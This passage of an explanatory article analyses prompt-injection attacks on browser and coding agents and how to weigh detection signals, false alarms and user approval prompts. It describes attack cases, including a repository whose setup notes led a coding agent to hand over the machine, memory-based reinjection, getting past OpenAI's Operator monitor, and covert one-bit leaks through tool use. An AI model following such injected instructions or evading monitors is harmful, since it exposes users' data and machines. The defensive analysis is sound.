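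The last checkpoint can come earlier than a designer would expect. In the Washington attack, the form submits itself as soon as the agent fills it in, so a hold on the "submit" button would be too late. The system would have to pause before the agent enters the text and show the user which site the text came from.

Agents often stopped the researchers' simple attempts by asking the user to confirm an action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are cautious about this result because earlier studies of browsers found that people overlook warnings and tire of permission requests.

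Some of the seven products avoid the problem by doing less. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot, a successor to the Bing Chat sidebar, did not fill in forms or control pages in the tests. Firefox's AI mode could not act on pages either, and when asked for a summary, it showed the user the page text it was sending to the model. Users in the Bing Chat tests could not see what the chatbot had read. Only Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements on the test pages, so at least one way of concealing injected text would fail in the other five.

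The study also suggests that investigators should look beyond a single session, because the cause of a strange answer may be in an earlier one. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could all draw on earlier chats when answering a question about a new page. Late in the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that a fictional person liked, using information from pages the researchers had visited before. Greshake and colleagues had anticipated this in 2023 with a mock application that could save notes. After a reset it behaved normally, but when the user asked it to read its notes from the previous conversation, it took in the injected text again.

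### A coding agent that kept to its task

Checks for task mismatch work badly if the attack follows the user's request step by step. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe such a case in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published in June 2026 by Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI systems. In their example, a developer downloads a software project and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get it running.

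Claude Code read the project's setup notes and installed what they listed. It then hit an ordinary error and followed the documented fix, which gave an outsider control of the machine. In Rehberger's 2024 demonstration, running a program was suspicious because the user had only wanted to visit a page. Here the developer had asked Claude Code to run a program, and a harmless project might have required the same commands.

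There was little evidence of the attack elsewhere. The malicious command arrived from outside during setup and was in none of the project's files. The developer's screen showed two routine status lines. A code scanner would have found a domain name lookup, and a network monitor would have recorded it, but software makes such lookups constantly. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that none of these records looks malicious on its own and that nobody examines them together.

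The machine's later connection to the attacker's server might have stood out in a network log, but by then the malicious command was already running. It ran under the developer's own user account, so again there was no unusual login. The attacker could have read any passwords and access keys stored in that environment.

This was one demonstration on one product, and Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how often it worked, but it exposes a weakness in the log of an agent's actions. In Rehberger's run, the permission change and the launch were separate commands, and an operator could have stopped Claude between them. In the 0DIN run, a single harmless-looking command started a script that carried out the remaining steps. The log would have listed everything Claude Code requested but not the script's harmful action.

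The agent could last have paused for approval just before it ran that command. Pausing there would have achieved little if the developer had seen only the command, since approving it was sensible. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents also show the contents of any script the command will start and anything the script downloads while it runs.

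## Deciding when a signal justifies holding an action

Every hold interrupts somebody, usually in a session where nothing is wrong. Whether a signal justifies one depends on four questions. It helps to ask them in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones pointless:

1. Does the signal appear before the last checkpoint?
2. How often does it also appear in harmless work?
3. How bad is the action, and can anyone undo it?
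4. Who will answer the hold?

A signal that appears in time can still be useless if the check for it is slow. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for the user. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Rehberger's account of testing it, describes pauses of 20 seconds or more before some confirmation requests appeared. A pause that long does no harm before an agent sends an email, because the email can wait. But to stop an image leak, a chat page would have to hold back every answer, including the harmless ones, until such a check had finished.

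### Stopping an attack and detecting one

Deciding whether to hold an action requires knowing a check's detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Companies publish detection rates and attack success rates, which are easy to confuse. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. It may be low because a check caught the attacks, because the model ignored them, or because the attacks were weak.

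Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that 88% of attacks were prevented with new training and classifiers in place, compared with 74% without them. Together, the two measures stopped a little over half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The 88% includes attacks that the model simply ignored, so it is not a detection rate. The classifiers' own detection rate could be well below 88%, or above it if they also flagged attacks that the model was going to ignore.

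The card also gives a false positive rate of 0.5%, which is hard to interpret. All the test tasks contained an attack, so Anthropic presumably counted false alarms on other, harmless material. The card doesn't describe that material or specify whether the rate is per task or per screenshot.

Anthropic's newer cards mostly report attack success rates. The table gives results from the card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). It shows the share of attempts that succeeded against that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 when the models reasoned at length before acting.

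| Setting | Test | Opus 4.8, without and with safeguards | Opus 5, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03%, 2.09% | 0.56%, 0.18% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14%, 5.11% | 0.54%, 0.25% |
| Web browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5%, 0.08% | 3.70%, 0% |

The safeguards in the first two settings were probes, which scan what a tool returns. In the browser, Anthropic tested auto mode, which adds a classifier for the agent's actions.

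For Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut successful attacks by 28% in computer use, 70% in coding and more than 99% in the browser, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. The extra classifier may account for some of the browser result. Results also depend on the version of the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, an older set lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

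These tests are harsher than most real attacks in that the attackers could refine their text over many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the success rates don't measure how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

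OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other applications. A higher score is better, unlike a higher attack success rate. The Opus 5 card does compare the two companies' models on one outside benchmark. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

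Anthropic's September cards continue the trend. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on the outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. More robust models reduce the number of hijacks, so if the check stays the same, a smaller share of its alarms will be real.

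### What Operator's monitor caught

OpenAI published something much closer to a detection rate for Operator. A separate monitor examined the agent's screen and paused the task if it found a suspected injection. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the monitor caught 99% of 77 injection attempts collected from red-teaming sessions, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It missed one borderline example, which didn't succeed against Operator.

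The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about 0.34%. The share of harmless tasks interrupted would probably be much higher, because a task can involve many screens. If each task had 50 screens and each screen had an independent 0.34% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless tasks would be interrupted at least once. The true share is probably lower than 15%, because screens within a task resemble one another and false alarms would tend to cluster.

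OpenAI also reports a precision of 90%, so nine in ten alarms on the test set were correct. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the data. If only one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the same monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and its precision would be about 3%.

After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The fast update is encouraging, but the 79% figure may better indicate how the monitor does against attacks its developers haven't seen. Rehberger got past the monitor in his own tests and told OpenAI, and his demonstrations later stopped working.

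In a separate test, OpenAI measured how often the model itself followed injected text, using 31 scenarios to which older versions had been vulnerable. The final model was susceptible in 23% of them, compared with 62% without mitigations. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May, the figure fell to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI (2025) left the monitor unchanged at that point and described it as the primary layer of defence.

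### One real alarm in 58

Suppose an AI service has a million sessions, and injected text has hijacked 100 of them. A check catches 88% of hijacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions. Both rates come from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, but the 88% is only a proxy for a detection rate, and the 100 hijacks are assumed.

The check flags 88 of the 100 hijacked sessions. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 sessions, or about 5,000, so only about 1 in 58 alarms is real.

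In general, the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. The check is by no means weak. A flag is 176 times as common in hijacked sessions as in harmless ones, since 0.88 divided by 0.005 is 176. But harmless sessions outnumber hijacked ones by 9,999 to 1, so most flags still come from harmless sessions.

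The same check looks very different at other base rates:

| Hijacked sessions in a million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 on average | 5,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 100 | 88 | 5,000 | 1 in 58 |
| 10,000 | 8,800 | 4,950 | 64 in 100 |

At the middle rate, catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If a check caught all 100 hijacks with the same false positive rate, only 1 alarm in 51 would be real. Halving the false positive rate would make that about 1 in 29. A higher advertised detection rate may therefore matter less to the person who answers the alarms than a lower false positive rate.

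The base rate also varies between sessions. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. Once somebody has confirmed an injection on a page or in an email, other sessions that read the same text are far more likely to be hijacked than the average session. For those sessions, a signal that was too weak to justify a hold before the injection was confirmed may easily justify one afterward.

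### A second check on the flagged sessions

A check that takes little compute can run on every session and send the few it flags to a more careful check. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the hijacks sent to it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless sessions. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it keeps 79 of the 88 true alarms and about 100 of the 5,000 false ones, so about 44% of the remaining alarms are real. However, nine more hijacks are missed, because the second check can dismiss true alarms but can't catch hijacks that the first check missed.

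Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about a harmless session just because the first one was. Two checks that read the same text are rarely independent. For example, the orders quoted in an article about prompt injection may trigger both. If the second check wrongly kept half of the false alarms instead of 2%, 2,500 would remain, and only about 1 alarm in 33 would be real. Both checks may well also miss the same attack if it comes in an email that looks like ordinary office mail.

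Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a second check to clear false alarms from the first. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, the fast first stage errs towards blocking and wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the false positive rate of the full process at 0.4%. At these rates, the first stage would stop about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions and the full process would stop 4, so the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms.

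The full process also misses 17% of actions in which the agent did more than the user wanted. Because those actions were real, the figure is more realistic than one from invented attacks. But they weren't injections, so the 83% it catches isn't a detection rate for hijacks.

Checks are more likely to fail separately when they use different evidence. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives this as the reason for combining probes with an action classifier in auto mode. The design seems sound, since an article about prompt injection might set off the probes, but an agent that only summarises it takes no suspicious action. However, two checks of this kind might still have failed together in the 0DIN demonstration, where both the setup notes and the command looked ordinary.

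### TaskTracker looks inside the model

Another way to get different evidence is to examine the model instead of its text. Microsoft's TaskTracker technique looks for injections in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. It compares the activations before and after the model reads outside material. A large shift of a certain kind suggests that the material has changed which task the model is carrying out.

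The signal is available once the model has read the page, before it writes an address or requests a click, so there is time to hold the action in every kind of attack that the early demonstrations covered. The signal may also help with injected text that a filter would not flag, because it depends less on the wording than on how the text affects the model.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this signal, which rules out users and operators whose agents run on another company's model. The signal must also appear in harmless cases. For example, when a user asks an assistant to follow the directions in a document, the document is supposed to change what the model does next.

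Microsoft's account of its defences doesn't give TaskTracker's error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether 1 alarm in 5 would be real or 1 in 500. TaskTracker would probably add more to a text filter than a second text filter would. But if a page leads the model to treat a harmful step as part of the user's task, the activations TaskTracker monitors may shift very little.

### Actions that nobody can undo

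The same probability of a hijack can justify holding one action and not another. Suppose each pause takes a minute of the user's time and 1 alarm in 58 is real. Users then wait a total of 58 minutes for each hijack the service gets a chance to stop, so the pauses are worthwhile if undoing the hijack would take more than about an hour. Removing an unwanted calendar entry takes much less time than that, but dealing with a stolen password could take far more. With the independent second check in the example, the total wait per hijack falls to a little over two minutes.

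Weighing minutes of delay against a leaked medical record is crude, since no amount of saved time makes up for the leak. But the comparison shows why the threshold for acting on a signal should depend on the action being held. A weak signal may be enough to delay an irreversible action. If the user can undo the result in seconds, even a fairly strong signal may not justify a pause.

OpenAI sorted Operator's actions roughly by how much harm they could do and how easily somebody could reverse it. Buying shoes could leave the user with the wrong pair, so Operator was meant to ask before completing a purchase. It was not supposed to trade stocks at all. On some sensitive sites, including email services, a "watch mode" paused the task when the user became inactive or left the page.

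The model also made harmful errors when no attacker was involved. OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users and found 13 such errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that asking users to confirm actions reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

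Across 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. The newer model reached 94%, and asked every time in the tests that involved financial transactions. These figures measure how often the agent asked, not whether the user answered correctly. They come from tests of the model's mistakes, and a model following injected text might ask less reliably. In Rehberger's tests, Operator usually asked before it changed anything, but the first time he got it to change an account's status message, it did so without asking, which he couldn't reproduce.

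A developer's program that pauses every payment or outgoing email avoids that problem, at the cost of pausing the many harmless ones too.

### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which frequent pauses lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts by August 2026.

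If nearly every command is safe, a perfectly attentive user might approve more than 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic got better evidence from a test that placed a dangerous command among routine ones. According to the software blog Hyrax, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught it, while the auto mode classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

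These are actual detection rates for both people and software, but they cover dangerous commands in general, not injections specifically. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the data to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

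If 1 alarm in 58 is real and the user catches only 13.6% of the real ones, the system has to pause about 425 times to stop one hijack. At a minute per pause, that takes about seven hours. People may do better with a rare warning than with a prompt for every command, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed hold. But a designer can't assume that asking the user will stop a hijack.

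Hyrax also reports that users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. There may be dozens of commands, and each is harder to connect with the goal. But approving a plan can't stop an injection the agent encounters later unless the software checks that the agent follows the plan.

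The information in a prompt also matters. The most detailed message Rehberger saw in Operator explained what the agent was about to do and why the task had paused. Most of the others contained only a general notice that websites might include instructions conflicting with the user's, so the user couldn't tell which site or text had caused the alarm. Many people would probably continue if they saw a vague warning in the middle of a task they had requested.

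A useful message would show the action in full and, if known, the outside text that led to it. OpenAI's warning about unverified links does part of this by showing the address, but the user still has to recognise their own data there.

Someone other than the user can respond to a warning. When Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier flags something, the application has to block it or take some other action, and a company's security team can see the alert beside other incidents. The team is better than the user at recognising an attack, but the user knows whether they meant to send a particular file. Claude Code's auto mode leaves most decisions to software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user eventually sees a permission prompt if Claude keeps trying to take actions that the classifier has blocked. The user therefore reviews only a small number of cases, and the repeated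 attempts are a reason for suspicion.

### Disagreement over what to rely on

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all use several kinds of defence and differ mostly on which one should still work when the others fail.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, which adapt to many kinds of action and interrupt people less than constant permission prompts do. But classifiers are sometimes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode can let a risky action through if the user's intention is ambiguous or if Claude knows too little about its surroundings. It recommends using auto mode in isolated environments to limit the damage from such mistakes.

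Microsoft prefers defences that guarantee a result where it can find them. It blocks known routes for leaks and lets organisations restrict which files Copilot may use. A block doesn't depend on detecting an attack, but it covers only routes that somebody has anticipated, and it can't be used on actions that users need, such as sending email from an email assistant. For those actions, Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent, which it admits makes the product less convenient.

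Leaks can also take routes that are hard to list in advance. Microsoft gives the example of a tool whose use has an effect that an outsider can observe. Injected text could make a secret determine whether the agent uses the tool, revealing one yes-or-no fact at a time. Microsoft's researchers are working on a more general method, FIDES, which tracks where information came from and controls where it may go.

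OpenAI also considers where information goes, and its check for public addresses works well against leaks. The check doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or sending an embarrassing letter. OpenAI has relied on confirmations and monitoring for those actions.

Simon Willison objects to these schemes' reliance on the user. When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, it advised people to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. An ordinary user doesn't know what a suspicious action looks like, particularly when an agent's normal work involves commands they have never seen.

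The planted-command test supports him, since most of the testers missed a dangerous command that a prompt had shown them. His objection applies to Microsoft's and OpenAI's consent requests as well as to Anthropic's advice. Defenders of consent can fairly reply that somebody has to decide whether an action was wanted, and that only the user knows. Firm blocks can't determine this, and a classifier can only infer it from the request.

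Both sides can be right, because recognising an attack is a different task from knowing what one wants. Somebody who has never heard of prompt injection can still say whether they meant to resign, or whether a stranger should receive a colleague's home address, but not whether a change of file permissions is normal. Holding an action for the user to decide therefore makes sense when the question can be put in terms of what they wanted and the software shows them the actual letter or address. Otherwise, it is better to block the action outright or leave the decision to somebody trained to read the command.
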